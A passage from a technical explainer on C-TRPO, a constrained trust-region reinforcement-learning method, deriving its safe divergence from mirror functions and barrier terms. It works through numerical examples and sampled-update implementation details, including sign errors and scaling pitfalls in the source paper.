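C-TRPO leaves the reward surrogate alone and needs neither a cut nor a projection to keep a safe policy safe. It maximises

$$\mathbb{A}_r(\pi') \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{C}}(\pi, \pi') \le \delta,$$

where the safe divergence $D_{\mathrm{C}}$ is the KL divergence plus a barrier term in the margin, and is infinite for policies at or beyond the limit.

C-TRPO and IPO both use a barrier, but IPO adds it to the objective, while C-TRPO builds it into the distance between the current policy and the next one. IPO's barrier pushes the policy away from the limit wherever the policy is, and training stops where this push balances the reward gradient. C-TRPO's barrier term and its slope are both zero when the two policies are the same, so it doesn't push the current policy away from the limit. At $p = 0.20$, where IPO with $m = 0.05$ stops, C-TRPO still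 has the full reward gradient and increases $p$. The best safe policy therefore remains $p = 0.25$, whatever the barrier's weight. Milosevic and colleagues' main argument for a trust-region method over a penalty is that it leaves the objective and its optimum unchanged.

The weight does affect how fast the agent approaches the limit. With a logarithmic barrier, each update near the limit covers at most a roughly constant fraction of the remaining margin, so the agent keeps approaching 0.25 without reaching it. A run that ends early also earns less reward than it could, but this gap shrinks with further training, whereas IPO's does not. CPO is much faster in the example, going from 0.15 to the limit in two updates, but it then has no margin if the next estimate is wrong.

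When the policy can move in more than one direction, its path changes too. Steps towards the limit use up the allowance $\delta$ quickly, while steps along it use hardly any, so the updates turn parallel to the limit while the policy is still some distance from it. CPO's updates turn only when its trust region touches the limit.

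## Building a policy distance from the cost limit

Milosevic and colleagues derive C-TRPO's safe divergence from a mirror function, a convex function of the occupancy measure. TRPO's distance also comes from a mirror function, and C-TRPO adds one term to that function to make the distance safe.

### Mirror functions and Bregman divergences

Take a convex function $\Phi$ and draw its tangent at a point $z$. At any other point $y$ the graph lies above this tangent, and the size of the gap is the Bregman divergence

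$$D_\Phi(y\,\|\,z) = \Phi(y) - \Phi(z) - \nabla\Phi(z)^\top (y-z).$$

For $\Phi(y) = y^2$, the gap is $(y-z)^2$, the squared distance. For any convex $\Phi$, the gap is never negative, and if $\Phi$ is strictly convex, it is zero only when $y = z$. Swapping $y$ and $z$ usually changes the gap.

In the one-state example, where the agent takes the risky action with probability $p$, a natural choice is $\Phi(p) = p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$. At $p = 0.20$, $\Phi$ is $-0.5004$ and its tangent drawn at $p = 0.25$ is $-0.5074$. The gap of 0.0070 is the KL divergence between the policies $p = 0.20$ and $p = 0.25$.

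If $\Phi$ is a sum of two functions, its divergence is the sum of their divergences, so adding a safety term to an existing mirror function adds a new term to the old distance. For neighbouring points $y$ and $z$, the divergence in either order is approximately $\tfrac12 (y-z)^\top \nabla^2\Phi\,(y-z)$, so only the second derivatives of $\Phi$ matter for small steps.

### The mirror function behind TRPO

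Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, found the mirror function that belongs to TRPO. It is the negative conditional entropy,

$$\Phi_{\mathrm K}(d) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\log\frac{d(s,a)}{d(s)},$$

where $d(s)$ is the total frequency of state $s$. The fraction is just the action probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. The function is zero for a deterministic policy and lowest for a policy that picks all actions with equal probability.

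To get the divergence, one needs the slope of $\Phi_{\mathrm K}$ with respect to a single frequency $d(s,a)$. The numerator contributes $\log \pi(a \mid s) + 1$. The denominator $d(s)$ appears in the terms of all actions in that state, and together these contribute $-1$. The slope is therefore $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, and the tangent drawn at a policy $\pi'$ has the value $\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a) \log \pi'(a \mid s)$ at the policy $\pi$. Subtracting this from $\Phi_{\mathrm K}(d_\pi)$ leaves

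$$\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi'(a \mid s)} = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

which is exactly the quantity that TRPO keeps below $\delta$. The calculation also proves that $\Phi_{\mathrm K}$ is convex, which is hard to see from the formula. An average of KL divergences cannot be negative, and a function that never falls below its tangents is convex.

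Schulman and colleagues put the current policy first. Neu and colleagues study mirror descent, the optimisation method that mirror functions are named after. It puts the new policy first, so it averages over the states that the new policy would visit. They interpret TRPO as an approximation to mirror descent that uses the current policy's state-visit frequencies instead.

The distance depends on the choice of mirror function. The ordinary negative entropy, $\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\log d(s,a)$, gives the KL divergence between two occupancy measures. This equals TRPO's distance plus the KL divergence between the two policies' state frequencies, so it also penalises changes in how often the agent visits each state.

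Müller and Montúfar (2022), in *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods*, show that each of these functions comes with its own natural gradient. Conditional entropy gives the one that Kakade proposed and TRPO uses, and ordinary entropy gives a later one by Morimura and colleagues. The general recipe is

$$G(\theta) = J^\top\, \nabla^2\Phi(d_\theta)\, J,$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of the occupancy measure with respect to the policy parameters $\theta$. For $\Phi = \Phi_{\mathrm K}$ the matrix $G$ is the Fisher matrix $F$. The second derivatives have to be those with respect to the occupancy measure. If one writes conditional entropy as a function of the action probabilities and differentiates that twice, extra terms appear, because the state frequencies change with the policy, and the result is no longer Kakade's matrix.

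Müller and Montúfar also point out that conditional entropy is not strictly convex over all probability distributions. It has no curvature when frequency moves from one state to another and the action probabilities stay the same. This is harmless within the occupancy polytope if every policy visits every state, because the policy then determines how often each state occurs.

### Adding a barrier in the margin

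The margin $b - \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,d(s,a)$ is linear in the occupancy measure. A convex function of a linear expression is convex, so any convex function $\phi$ of the margin can be part of a mirror function. Milosevic and colleagues define

$$\Phi_{\mathrm C}(d) = \Phi_{\mathrm K}(d) + \beta\,\phi\Big(b - \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,d(s,a)\Big),$$

with a weight $\beta > 0$. Their two candidates for the barrier $\phi$ are $-\log x$ and $x\log x$, where $x$ stands for the margin.

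The slope of the barrier must fall to $-\infty$ as the margin shrinks to zero. Milosevic and colleagues write this condition as $\phi'(x) \to +\infty$, but no convex function on the positive numbers can satisfy that, because its slope cannot increase as $x$ gets smaller. The slopes of their barriers, $-1/x$ and $\log x + 1$, both go to $-\infty$. The sign error doesn't affect their theory, which requires only that the size of the slope grow without bound, as Müller and Montúfar state the condition.

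Let $u = b - V_c(\pi)$ be the margin of the current policy and $u' = b - V_c(\pi')$ that of the proposal. Raising $d(s,a)$ by one unit lowers the margin by $c(s,a)$, so the slope of the barrier with respect to $d(s,a)$ is $-\phi'\,c(s,a)$. Inserting this into the definition of the Bregman divergence gives the safe divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm C}(\pi,\pi') = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot \mid s)\big) + \beta\,\Big[\phi(u) - \phi(u') - \phi'(u')\,(u-u')\Big].$$

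The bracket is the Bregman divergence of $\phi$ between the old margin and the new one. When it is written in terms of costs, the last term changes sign and becomes $+\,\phi'(u')\,(V_c(\pi) - V_c(\pi'))$. One line in the appendix of Milosevic and colleagues keeps the minus sign, so the expression can become negative. The lines before and after it are correct, and so is the formula in their main text.

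### Why the distance becomes infinite

The bracket equals the integral of $\phi'(t) - \phi'(u')$ over all margins $t$ between $u'$ and $u$. Suppose the proposal moves towards the limit, so that $u'$ shrinks while $u$ stays fixed. The integrand is never negative, and on the upper half of the original margin, from $u/2$ to $u$, it is at least $\phi'(u/2) - \phi'(u')$. Once $u'$ is below $u/2$, the bracket is therefore at least

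$$\frac{u}{2}\,\big(\phi'(u/2) - \phi'(u')\big),$$

and this grows without bound as $\phi'(u')$ falls to $-\infty$.

The trust region is the set of proposals with $D_{\mathrm C}(\pi,\pi') \le \delta$. Since the KL part is never negative, the bracket is at most $\delta/\beta$ for all of them, which keeps $u'$ above some positive minimum. Every trust region with a finite radius therefore lies strictly inside the safe set. This holds for exact expected costs, but a learning algorithm has only estimates of them and has to use a sampled substitute for $D_{\mathrm C}$.

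The argument also depends on the current policy coming first. The table shows what happens to each barrier if one swaps the policies.

| | $-\log x$ | $x\log x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy first | $\frac{u}{u'} + \log\frac{u'}{u} - 1$ | $u\log\frac{u}{u'} - u + u'$ |
| Value as $u'$ goes to zero | infinite | infinite |
| Proposal first | $\frac{u'}{u} - \log\frac{u'}{u} - 1$ | $u'\log\frac{u'}{u} - u' + u$ |
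| Value as $u'$ goes to zero | infinite | $u$ |

With $x\log x$ and the proposal as the first argument, the barrier term at the limit is no larger than the current margin. Starting from $p = 0.20$ with $\beta = 1$, the term at the limit is 0.05, five times a radius of 0.01. But once the margin is below about 0.01, a single update can reach the limit. The KL divergence has the same weakness when the proposal comes first. The distance from $p = 0.20$ to a policy that never takes the risky action is then only 0.22, whereas it is infinite with the current policy first. The barrier and the KL divergence share this weakness because $x\log x$ is the function behind the KL divergence, and the barrier treats the margin like the probability of one more outcome.

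This matters in practice because the substitute distance that C-TRPO computes from samples takes the proposed policy as its first argument. Milosevic and colleagues therefore set the distance to infinity for any proposal predicted to leave no margin below the cost limit.

### The curvature near the limit

For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the parameters, let $h$ be the gradient of the expected cost. The margin changes by about $-h^\top\Delta\theta$. The barrier term and its first derivative are both zero at the current policy, so its leading part is $\tfrac12\beta\,\phi''(u)\,(h^\top\Delta\theta)^2$. The curvature of the cost itself drops out, because it appears only multiplied by that first derivative. Together with the KL part, this gives

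$$D_{\mathrm C} \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta, \qquad H = F + \beta\,\phi''(u)\,h h^\top .$$

The barrier adds no distance to a step parallel to the limit, because the matrix $h h^\top$, the outer product of the cost gradient with itself, contributes zero when $h^\top\Delta\theta = 0$. For any other step, the extra distance grows with $\phi''(u)$ as the margin shrinks. The barrier therefore flattens TRPO's ellipsoid in one direction and leaves its extent parallel to the limit unchanged.

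C-TRPO then takes TRPO's step with $H$ in place of $F$. Because $H$ differs from $F$ by the outer product of a single vector, one can write the direction explicitly. With $q = \beta\,\phi''(u)$ and the reward gradient $g$,

$$H^{-1}g = F^{-1}(g - \nu h), \qquad \nu = \frac{q\,h^\top F^{-1} g}{1 + q\,h^\top F^{-1} h}.$$

CPO's step has the same form, but $\nu$ is zero until the cost limit restricts the step. In C-TRPO, $\nu$ is positive whenever TRPO's direction would raise the cost, and it rises smoothly as the margin shrinks, approaching the value at which the step would leave the cost unchanged.

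Suppose the policy can move in two directions, one across the limit and one along it. Let $F$ be the identity matrix and $h$ a unit vector, with a reward gradient of length 1 at 45 degrees to it. The margin is 0.05, with $\delta = 0.01$ and $\beta = 1$. One update then has these effects, according to the linear predictions that the methods use:

| Method | Rise in cost | Movement along the limit | Gain in reward |
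|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.141 |
| CPO | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.129 |
| C-TRPO, $x\log x$ | 0.007 | 0.138 | 0.102 |
| C-TRPO, $-\log x$ | 0.0004 | 0.141 | 0.100 |

TRPO uses twice the available margin, and CPO uses all of it. C-TRPO uses very little of the margin and nearly the whole radius to move along the limit, so it moves further in that direction than either of them. Its reward gain on this update is about a fifth smaller than CPO's, but the remaining margin helps protect against errors in the cost estimate.

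The term $(h^\top\Delta\theta)^2$ does not depend on the sign of the change, so the barrier also slows steps that lower the cost. The exact divergence allows larger steps away from the limit than toward it, but for $-\log x$ the difference is small. With $\beta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, one update can shrink the margin by at most 13 per cent and widen it by at most 16 per cent. A policy with a margin of 0.001 can therefore widen it only to about 0.0012 in one update, even if the reward also favours moving away.

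### Choosing the barrier

At $p = 0.20$ in the one-state example, the KL divergence has curvature $1/(0.2 \times 0.8) = 6.25$. The margin is 0.05 and the cost gradient is 1, so with $\beta = 1$, $-\log x$ adds $1/0.05^2 = 400$ to the curvature and $x\log x$ adds $1/0.05 = 20$. With $\delta = 0.01$, the full step is $\sqrt{0.02/H}$, where $H$ is the total curvature.

| Distance | Curvature $H$ | Full step | New $p$ | Edge of the exact trust region |
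|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL only (TRPO) | 6.25 | 0.057 | 0.257 | 0.260 |
| KL and $x\log x$ | 26.25 | 0.028 | 0.228 | 0.224 |
| KL and $-\log x$ | 406.25 | 0.007 | 0.207 | 0.206 |

With either barrier, this full step stays inside the safe set but lands slightly outside the exact trust region, because the quadratic approximation leaves out how fast the barrier steepens. A line search therefore has to shorten the step.

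Closer to the limit, the approximation becomes unreliable for $x\log x$. At $p = 0.24$ the margin is 0.01 and the full step is 0.014, which takes the agent over the limit to 0.254. The full step crosses the limit whenever the margin is below about 0.018. The exact divergence is infinite beyond the limit, so a line search that checks it would still reject the step. With $-\log x$, the full step is never more than about 14 per cent of the margin.

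The exact trust regions differ just as much. Under $x\log x$, a single update can use up about 84 per cent of a margin of 0.01. An agent that starts from $p = 0.20$ and always moves to the edge of its trust region gets within 0.001 of the limit in four updates with $x\log x$, but needs about 29 with $-\log x$. The faster approach earns reward sooner, but the remaining margin is soon far smaller than any realistic error in the cost estimate. The weaker barrier also makes it easier to move away from the limit. From a margin of 0.001, $x\log x$ lets the agent return to a margin of about 0.013 in one update.

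Both barriers belong to a family with second derivative $1/x^\sigma$, which Müller and Montúfar use for the occupancy measure itself. Setting $\sigma = 1$ gives $x\log x$, and $\sigma = 2$ gives $-\log x$. Below $\sigma = 1$ the slope at zero is finite, so a large enough trust region would reach the cost limit. C-TRPO needs a barrier that prevents this for trust regions of any size, and $x\log x$ is the weakest one in the family that does.

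The units of cost also matter. The term for $-\log x$ contains only the ratio of the two margins, so rescaling costs doesn't change it. The term for $x\log x$ is in units of cost, so it scales with them. In the one-state example with $\gamma = 0.99$, dropping the factor $1-\gamma$ raises the limit from 0.25 to 25. The curvature that $x\log x$ contributes at $p = 0.20$ then rises from 20 to 2,000, and the full step shrinks from 0.028 to 0.003. A value of $\beta$ that works for $x\log x$ on one scale can be a hundred times too strong or too weak on another.

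Milosevic and colleagues use $x\log x$ in all their main experiments because it performed better than the alternative. The easier retreat may be part of the reason, though they do not test this. In their paper on C3PO, the successor to C-TRPO, they write the barrier term with $-\log x$.

### Several limits, and limits that are not linear

With several kinds of cost, each gets its own barrier and weight, and the curvature matrix becomes

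$$H = F + \sum_i \beta_i\,\phi''(u_i)\,h_i h_i^\top .$$

The barrier terms are never negative, so if their weighted sum is at most $\delta$, each weighted term is too, and every policy in the trust region satisfies all the cost limits. The update doesn't need PCPO's sequence of projections or a search for the constraints that matter.

The nearest limit has the strongest influence, and how much stronger depends on the barrier. For margins of 0.05 and 0.20 and equal weights, the two second derivatives are 400 and 25 with $-\log x$, but 20 and 5 with $x\log x$. Each additional limit can remove a direction in which the agent moves freely. If there are as many independent cost gradients as directions, no step is parallel to all the limits, so the agent moves slowly in every direction near a corner of the safe set.

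Milosevic and Scherf extend this geometry to objectives and constraints that are not linear in the occupancy measure. Methods such as TRPO use only the slope of the objective at the current policy, so they need little change to handle a curved objective, whose slope takes the place of the reward. In their demonstration on a five-by-five grid, two policies had to behave as differently from each other as possible while staying within 0.1 bits of an initial policy's behaviour, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. The method based on this geometry found a nearly optimal solution.

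If the constraint is convex but not linear, the margin is a concave function of the occupancy measure, and the barrier term is guaranteed to be convex only if $\phi$ decreases everywhere. The function $-\log x$ does, but $x\log x$ decreases only up to $x = 1/e$ (about 0.37), so it may not give a valid mirror function for larger margins.

### The weight of the barrier

The weight $\beta$ sets how early the cost limit affects an update. As $\beta$ falls, the exact trust region grows. It eventually includes any given proposal that is strictly safe and strictly within the KL radius, because the proposal's barrier term is finite and $\beta$ times that term goes to zero. It never includes a proposal at or beyond the cost limit. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the region therefore approaches TRPO's trust region cut off at the cost limit, which is CPO's trust region. Achiam and colleagues put the new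 policy first in the KL divergence, so the match is exact only if C-TRPO uses the same order, as its sampled version does.

With $-\log x$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the trust region around $p = 0.20$ ends at 0.206 for $\beta = 1$. As $\beta$ falls to 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the endpoint rises to 0.216, 0.232 and 0.243, approaching CPO's 0.250.

As $\beta$ goes to zero, the exact region approaches CPO's, but the quadratic approximation does not, because $H$ goes to $F$ and the cut disappears from the formula. For $\beta = 0.001$, the full step leads to $p = 0.255$, close to TRPO's result, and only the line search keeps the agent safe. If the line search halves the step, the agent lands at 0.227, well short of CPO's 0.250. An implementation with a very small $\beta$ therefore approximates CPO poorly, since it computes nearly the same steps as TRPO and rejects the unsafe ones.

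A large weight nearly stops movement across the limit in both directions, leaving only movement along it. Milosevic and colleagues illustrate the effect of different weights on a problem with two states and two actions, following the natural gradient for $\Phi_{\mathrm C}$ from ten safe starting policies. No path crossed the limit with either $\beta = 0.01$ or $\beta = 1$, and the larger weight produced more cautious paths.

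With neural networks, they varied $\beta$ on a task in which a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for the distance it covers and incurs cost for moving too fast. Up to $\beta = 1$, a stronger barrier enforced the limit more strictly without reducing the final reward. Above that, the reward declined. They attribute this partly to noise, because the barrier term is harder to estimate than the KL divergence and a large weight amplifies its errors. They recommend $\beta = 1$, though for $x\log x$ this recommendation depends on costs being on a scale similar to theirs.

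## Computing the update from sampled experience

The exact safe divergence depends on $V_c(\pi')$, the expected cost of the proposed policy. The agent can only measure that cost by running the policy, but it needs the divergence to check whether the policy is safe to run. The line search compares several proposed policies per update, so the agent would have to run each of them, including the unsafe ones. The KL part avoids this problem because it averages over the states that the current policy visits, which the agent has already recorded.

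### The substitute divergence

Milosevic and colleagues replace the true change in cost, $V_c(\pi') - V_c(\pi)$, with the cost advantage $\mathbb{A}_c(\pi')$. As with TRPO's reward surrogate, the agent can estimate it for any proposal by reweighting the steps it has already recorded. With $u$ for the current margin, the predicted new margin is $u - \mathbb{A}_c(\pi')$, and the substitute divergence is

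$$\bar D_{\mathrm C}(\pi',\pi) = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi'(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big) + \beta\,\Big[\phi\big(u - \mathbb{A}_c(\pi')\big) - \phi(u) + \phi'(u)\,\mathbb{A}_c(\pi')\Big].$$

The proposed policy is now the first argument in both parts, whereas the exact divergence puts the current policy first. Milosevic and colleagues justify the swap in the KL part by citing common practice and noting that the two versions agree to second order.

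The barrier term is easier to read when written in terms of $w = \mathbb{A}_c(\pi')/u$, the share of the margin that the proposal is predicted to use up. The bracketed expression becomes $-\log(1-w) - w$ for the barrier $-\log x$, and $u\,[\,w + (1-w)\log(1-w)\,]$ for $x\log x$.

An implementation has to get two details right, and the first is the sign before $\phi'(u)$ in the sampled estimate. It should be a plus, but the general formula in Milosevic and colleagues has a minus, repeating their sign error from the exact divergence. With a minus, the curvature argument below fails. Their specific formula for $x\log x$, the barrier they use in the experiments, is correct.

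Second, the cost advantage has to be on the same scale as the margin. Belouadah and colleagues, who define expected cost without the factor $1-\gamma$, multiply the sampled average of the advantages by $1/(1-\gamma)$ before adding it to the cost. Milosevic and colleagues include the factor in their advantages, so following their definitions literally makes the predicted change too small. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a move from $p = 0.20$ to $p = 0.30$ in the one-state example would then appear to raise the cost by 0.001 instead of 0.1, and the barrier would hardly change. Computing the advantages from the plain discounted sum avoids this error.

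Even on the right scale, the cost advantage is only an approximation. In the earlier example, an agent goes on with probability $x$ and is then careless with probability $y$, so it fails with probability $xy$. For changes $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$, the cost advantage is $y\,\Delta x + x\,\Delta y$, but the true change is larger by $\Delta x\,\Delta y$. The cost advantage omits this product because it uses the old frequency of the second decision, while an agent that goes on more often has more opportunities to be careless. For changes of 0.01 in both probabilities, the error is only 0.0001.

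### Why the curvature is the same

C-TRPO computes its step from the curvature of the substitute divergence at the current policy. The substitute is useful because it has the same curvature there as the safe divergence.

Write the bracket as a function $\Psi$ of the predicted cost change $z$:

$$\Psi(z) = \phi(u - z) - \phi(u) + \phi'(u)\,z .$$

At $z = 0$, $\Psi$ and $\Psi'$ are zero and $\Psi''$ equals $\phi''(u)$, as for the exact barrier term. The cost advantage and the true cost change also have the same gradient $h$ at the current policy. Their second derivatives differ, but they are multiplied by $\Psi'(0) = 0$, so they don't affect the curvature. Both divergences therefore have the curvature matrix $H = F + \beta\,\phi''(u)\,h h^\top$.

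The order of the arguments doesn't affect $H$ either, so the exact and the substitute divergence lead to the same full step. The two divergences first differ at third order in the step length, and this difference affects the line search and the shape of the trust region.

With sampled data, the equality holds only approximately. At the current policy, the estimated cost advantage is the average of the individual advantage estimates. This average is zero when the advantages are exact, but usually not when they are noisy. Suppose the margin is 0.04 and the estimates average 0.01. With $x\log x$ and $\beta = 1$, the current policy appears to be at a distance of 0.0014 from itself, which uses up 14 per cent of a radius of 0.01 before the policy has changed. Subtracting the average from all the estimates removes this error.

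### One iteration

An update of a policy within the cost limit proceeds as follows.

1. The agent runs the current policy and records states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. It estimates the expected cost from these trajectories and subtracts it from the limit $b$ to get the margin $u$. If the policy turns out to be unsafe, C-TRPO ignores reward for this update and only reduces cost.
3. It estimates the advantage of each recorded action, once for reward and once for cost. Each estimate relies on a critic, a network that predicts the discounted reward or cost that will follow a state. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) combines these predictions with what the agent recorded over the following steps.
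4. It forms the substitute divergence as a function of the policy parameters. The KL part is an average over the recorded states, and for the Gaussian policies that Milosevic and colleagues use on robots, each KL divergence has a closed formula. The barrier part needs only the margin and the reweighted cost advantages.
5. It computes the reward gradient $g$ and solves $Hx = g$ approximately with conjugate gradients. It then rescales the solution to the full length with TRPO's formula, using $H$ in place of $F$.
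6. It shortens this step until the substitute divergence is at most $\delta$. For each shorter step, it recalculates the KL divergence and the cost advantage from the same data, so the agent doesn't have to act again.

Milosevic and colleagues' formula for step 5 uses the gradient of the cost advantage, but their pseudocode uses the reward advantage. The formula must contain a misprint, because an agent following it would raise its cost as quickly as the trust region allowed.

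In the one-state example, suppose the estimates are exact, $p$ itself is the parameter, and the agent starts from $p = 0.20$ with $x\log x$, $\beta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$. The full step leads to $p = 0.228$, as before, where the barrier term is 0.0096 and the KL divergence is 0.0023. Their sum exceeds the radius $\delta$, so the line search rejects the step. Halving the step gives $p = 0.214$, where the sum is only about a quarter of the radius, while shortening it by a fifth gives $p = 0.222$, where the sum is about three quarters of the radius. The trust region ends at about $p = 0.2255$, so a finer line search can get closer to its edge.

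The margin is the estimate most sensitive to sampling error. At $p = 0.24$, the average cost over 1,000 recorded steps has a standard error of about 0.014, which is larger than the true margin of 0.01. With 20,000 steps, the standard error is still 0.003. These figures assume independent steps. A walking robot's steps are correlated, so it needs more of them for the same precision. If the agent at $p = 0.24$ estimates its margin as 0.02, its trust region extends to about 0.256, beyond the true limit.

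Milosevic and colleagues tested the effect of a related error by adding random noise to the cost critic's predictions for the four-legged robot. More noise increased the total amount by which the cost exceeded its limit during training. The final reward fell only slightly, even at a noise level of 0.5.

### What changes from TRPO and CPO

Compared with TRPO, C-TRPO needs a second critic, for cost, and an estimate of the margin. The remaining changes are in the divergence. Conjugate gradients need only products of $H$ with vectors, and

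$$Hv = Fv + \beta\,\phi''(u)\,(h^\top v)\,h ,$$

so once $h$ is known, the barrier adds one inner product and one multiple of a vector to each product. Near the cost limit, the barrier adds at most one very large eigenvalue to the matrix, and conjugate gradients typically need about one more iteration to deal with it.

CPO already needs both critics and the current cost, so C-TRPO requires no additional data. CPO solves two linear systems, one for $F^{-1}g$ and one for $F^{-1}h$, and then finds the multipliers of its two constraints, whereas C-TRPO solves only one system and has one constraint. This is consistent with Milosevic and colleagues' statement that C-TRPO adds no computational overhead compared with CPO.

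Belouadah and colleagues object that trust-region and projection methods are computationally demanding and sensitive to approximation errors because they have to solve quadratic programs with conjugate gradients and a line search. C-TRPO avoids CPO's quadratic program with a separate cost constraint, but it still needs the linear solve and the line search, and the objection about approximation errors applies to it fully. Achiam and colleagues describe CPO as a principled approximation of an algorithm with guarantees, and CPO satisfies the constraints only approximately. The same is true of C-TRPO.

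### What the reversed order does to the barrier

When the proposed policy is the first argument of the divergence, $-\log x$ still becomes infinite at the cost limit, but $x\log x$ does not. The calculations below follow from the published formulas and are not experimental results.

For $-\log x$, the barrier term depends only on the share $w$ of the margin that the step uses, so the largest permitted share is the same at every margin. In their paper on C3PO, Milosevic and colleagues solve for this share:

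$$w_{\max} = 1 + W\big(-e^{-1-\delta_B}\big),$$

where $W$ is the principal branch of the Lambert function, the inverse of $x e^x$, and $\delta_B$ is the radius available to the barrier. In C-TRPO, the barrier can use at most $\delta/\beta$. With $\beta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the formula gives about 13.5 per cent. The KL divergence uses some of the radius too, so the actual share is slightly smaller.

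For $x\log x$, the barrier term at the limit is only the current margin $u$, so it no longer prevents a step to the limit once $\beta u$ is below $\delta$. The table gives the largest share of the margin that the barrier term allows an update to use, again for $\beta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$.

| Current margin | $x\log x$, proposal first | $x\log x$, current policy first | $-\log x$, proposal first |
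|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 30% | 28% | 13.5% |
| 0.05 | 56% | 51% | 13.5% |
| 0.02 | 81% | 70% | 13.5% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 84% | 13.5% |
| 0.005 | 100% | 95% | 13.5% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 99.998% | 13.5% |

In the last two rows, the only remaining obstacle is that $\phi$ is defined only for positive margins. The line search therefore has to explicitly reject every proposal with a predicted margin of zero or less. In floating-point arithmetic, the logarithm of a negative number is NaN ("not a number"), and the comparison NaN > $\delta$ is false, so a line search that rejects a step only if its divergence exceeds $\delta$ would accept a step across the limit.

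With the correct check, an agent at $p = 0.245$ first tries the full step to 0.255, which the domain check rejects. It then tries the halved step to 0.24993, where the substitute divergence is 0.0047, less than half the radius. The line search accepts this step, so a single update shrinks the margin from 0.005 to 0.00007.

This close to the limit, the substitute trust region is much like CPO's, a KL region cut off at the predicted limit. Milosevic and colleagues write in one of their proofs that the barrier term goes to infinity at the limit, which contradicts their formula for $x\log x$. The proof's result, that the update approaches CPO's as $\beta$ goes to zero, still holds because the domain of $\phi$ provides the cutoff.

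### An infinite slope is not enough

In the slides *Natural policy gradient methods*, Müller, one of the developers of C-TRPO, explains the safety of such methods by the slope of the mirror function. If the slope becomes infinite at the boundary, natural gradients, mirror descent and trust-region methods are all guaranteed to stay inside it. Müller gives both barriers as examples and writes the trust region with the proposal as the first argument of the divergence.

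The argument is correct for mirror descent, which subtracts the divergence from the objective. A step therefore ends where the slope of the divergence balances the slope of the reward. In the one-state example without the KL term, the agent would maximise $p' - \tfrac{1}{\eta}D$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $D$ is the $x\log x$ term with the proposal first. The new margin would be $u\,e^{-\eta}$, which is positive for every finite step size.

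A trust region bounds the value of the divergence. When the proposal is the divergence's first argument, $x\log x$ has an infinite slope at the limit but a finite value there, so a large enough radius includes the limit. Because the slope is so steep near the limit, a slightly shorter step towards it lowers the divergence by much more, which leaves the agent room to move along the limit. The best policy in the region is therefore strictly inside the limit whenever the agent can also gain reward by moving parallel to it.

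How far inside depends on the angle between the reward gradient and the cost gradient. Suppose the policy can move in two directions, $F$ is the identity matrix, the cost gradient has length 1 and the margin is 0.005. With the quadratic form of the KL divergence, $\beta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the best policy in the region uses the following shares of the margin:

| Angle between reward and cost gradients | Share of the margin used |
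|---|---|
| 45° | 13% |
| 10° | 53% |
| 2° | 96% |
| 0° | 100% |

The one-state example is the extreme case, since the agent can increase its reward only by incurring more cost. A network with thousands of parameters usually has other ways to improve, but these can run out as training progresses. At an optimum where the cost limit binds, the reward gradient is parallel to the cost gradient, because otherwise the agent could still improve without raising its cost. The angle between them therefore shrinks as the policy approaches the best safe one, and the barrier becomes weakest when the agent is closest to the limit.

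### A proposal that passes and is unsafe

The domain check can fail even with perfect data because it uses predicted costs. In the two-decision example, suppose the limit on the failure probability is 0.1. The current policy goes on with probability 0.3 and is then careless with probability 0.3, so it fails with probability 0.09, leaving a margin of 0.01. The proposal raises the probabilities of going on and of then being careless to 0.3163 each.

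The increase predicted from the cost advantage is 0.0098, which leaves a margin of 0.0002. With $x\log x$ and $\beta = 1$, the barrier term is 0.0090 and the KL term is 0.0008. Their total of 0.0098 is within the radius of 0.01, but the true failure probability is 0.10007, slightly over the limit. The substitute trust region can therefore contain unsafe policies even when every estimate is exact.

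With $-\log x$, the barrier term of this proposal would be 2.9, almost three hundred times the radius. $-\log x$ limits the agent to using 13.5 per cent of its margin, which leaves room for both error in the cost advantage and noise in the margin.

### Remedies and the scale of costs

Sampling does not require reversing the order of the policies in the barrier term. Putting the current policy first requires only the same two estimates and changes only the line search. The unsafe proposal above would then have a barrier term of 0.029 and fail the test.

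However, this remedy adds little protection when the margin is very small. With a margin of 0.001, the original order still allows the agent to use 99.998 per cent of it. The predicted margin stays positive, but any realistic error in the cost estimate is far larger than what remains. The choice of barrier matters more here than the order of the arguments. An implementation can switch to $-\log x$, which makes the agent approach the limit more slowly, or keep $x\log x$ and have the line search reject any step that uses more than a fixed share of the margin. C3PO is based on such a share.

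How often an agent enters this regime depends on the units of cost, because the $x\log x$ term grows with them. Milosevic and colleagues test their algorithms on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, with a cost limit of 25. If an implementation measures the margin and the cost advantage in these units, a margin of 0.01 is 0.04 per cent of the limit, and the agent will rarely be that close. At a margin of 5, the barrier allows the agent to use only about 6 per cent of it, less than $-\log x$ would. But if an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the implementation uses the average cost per step, the same limit becomes 0.025, and a policy enters the regime as soon as its cost exceeds 0.015, which is 60 per cent of the limit.

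## Recovering from violations and diagnosing a run

The safe divergence is defined only around a policy with a positive margin, and the agent's policy may not have one. A randomly initialized network may exceed the limit from the start. A safe policy can also exceed it later, because the cost advantage is only an approximation or because the margin estimated from the data was too high.

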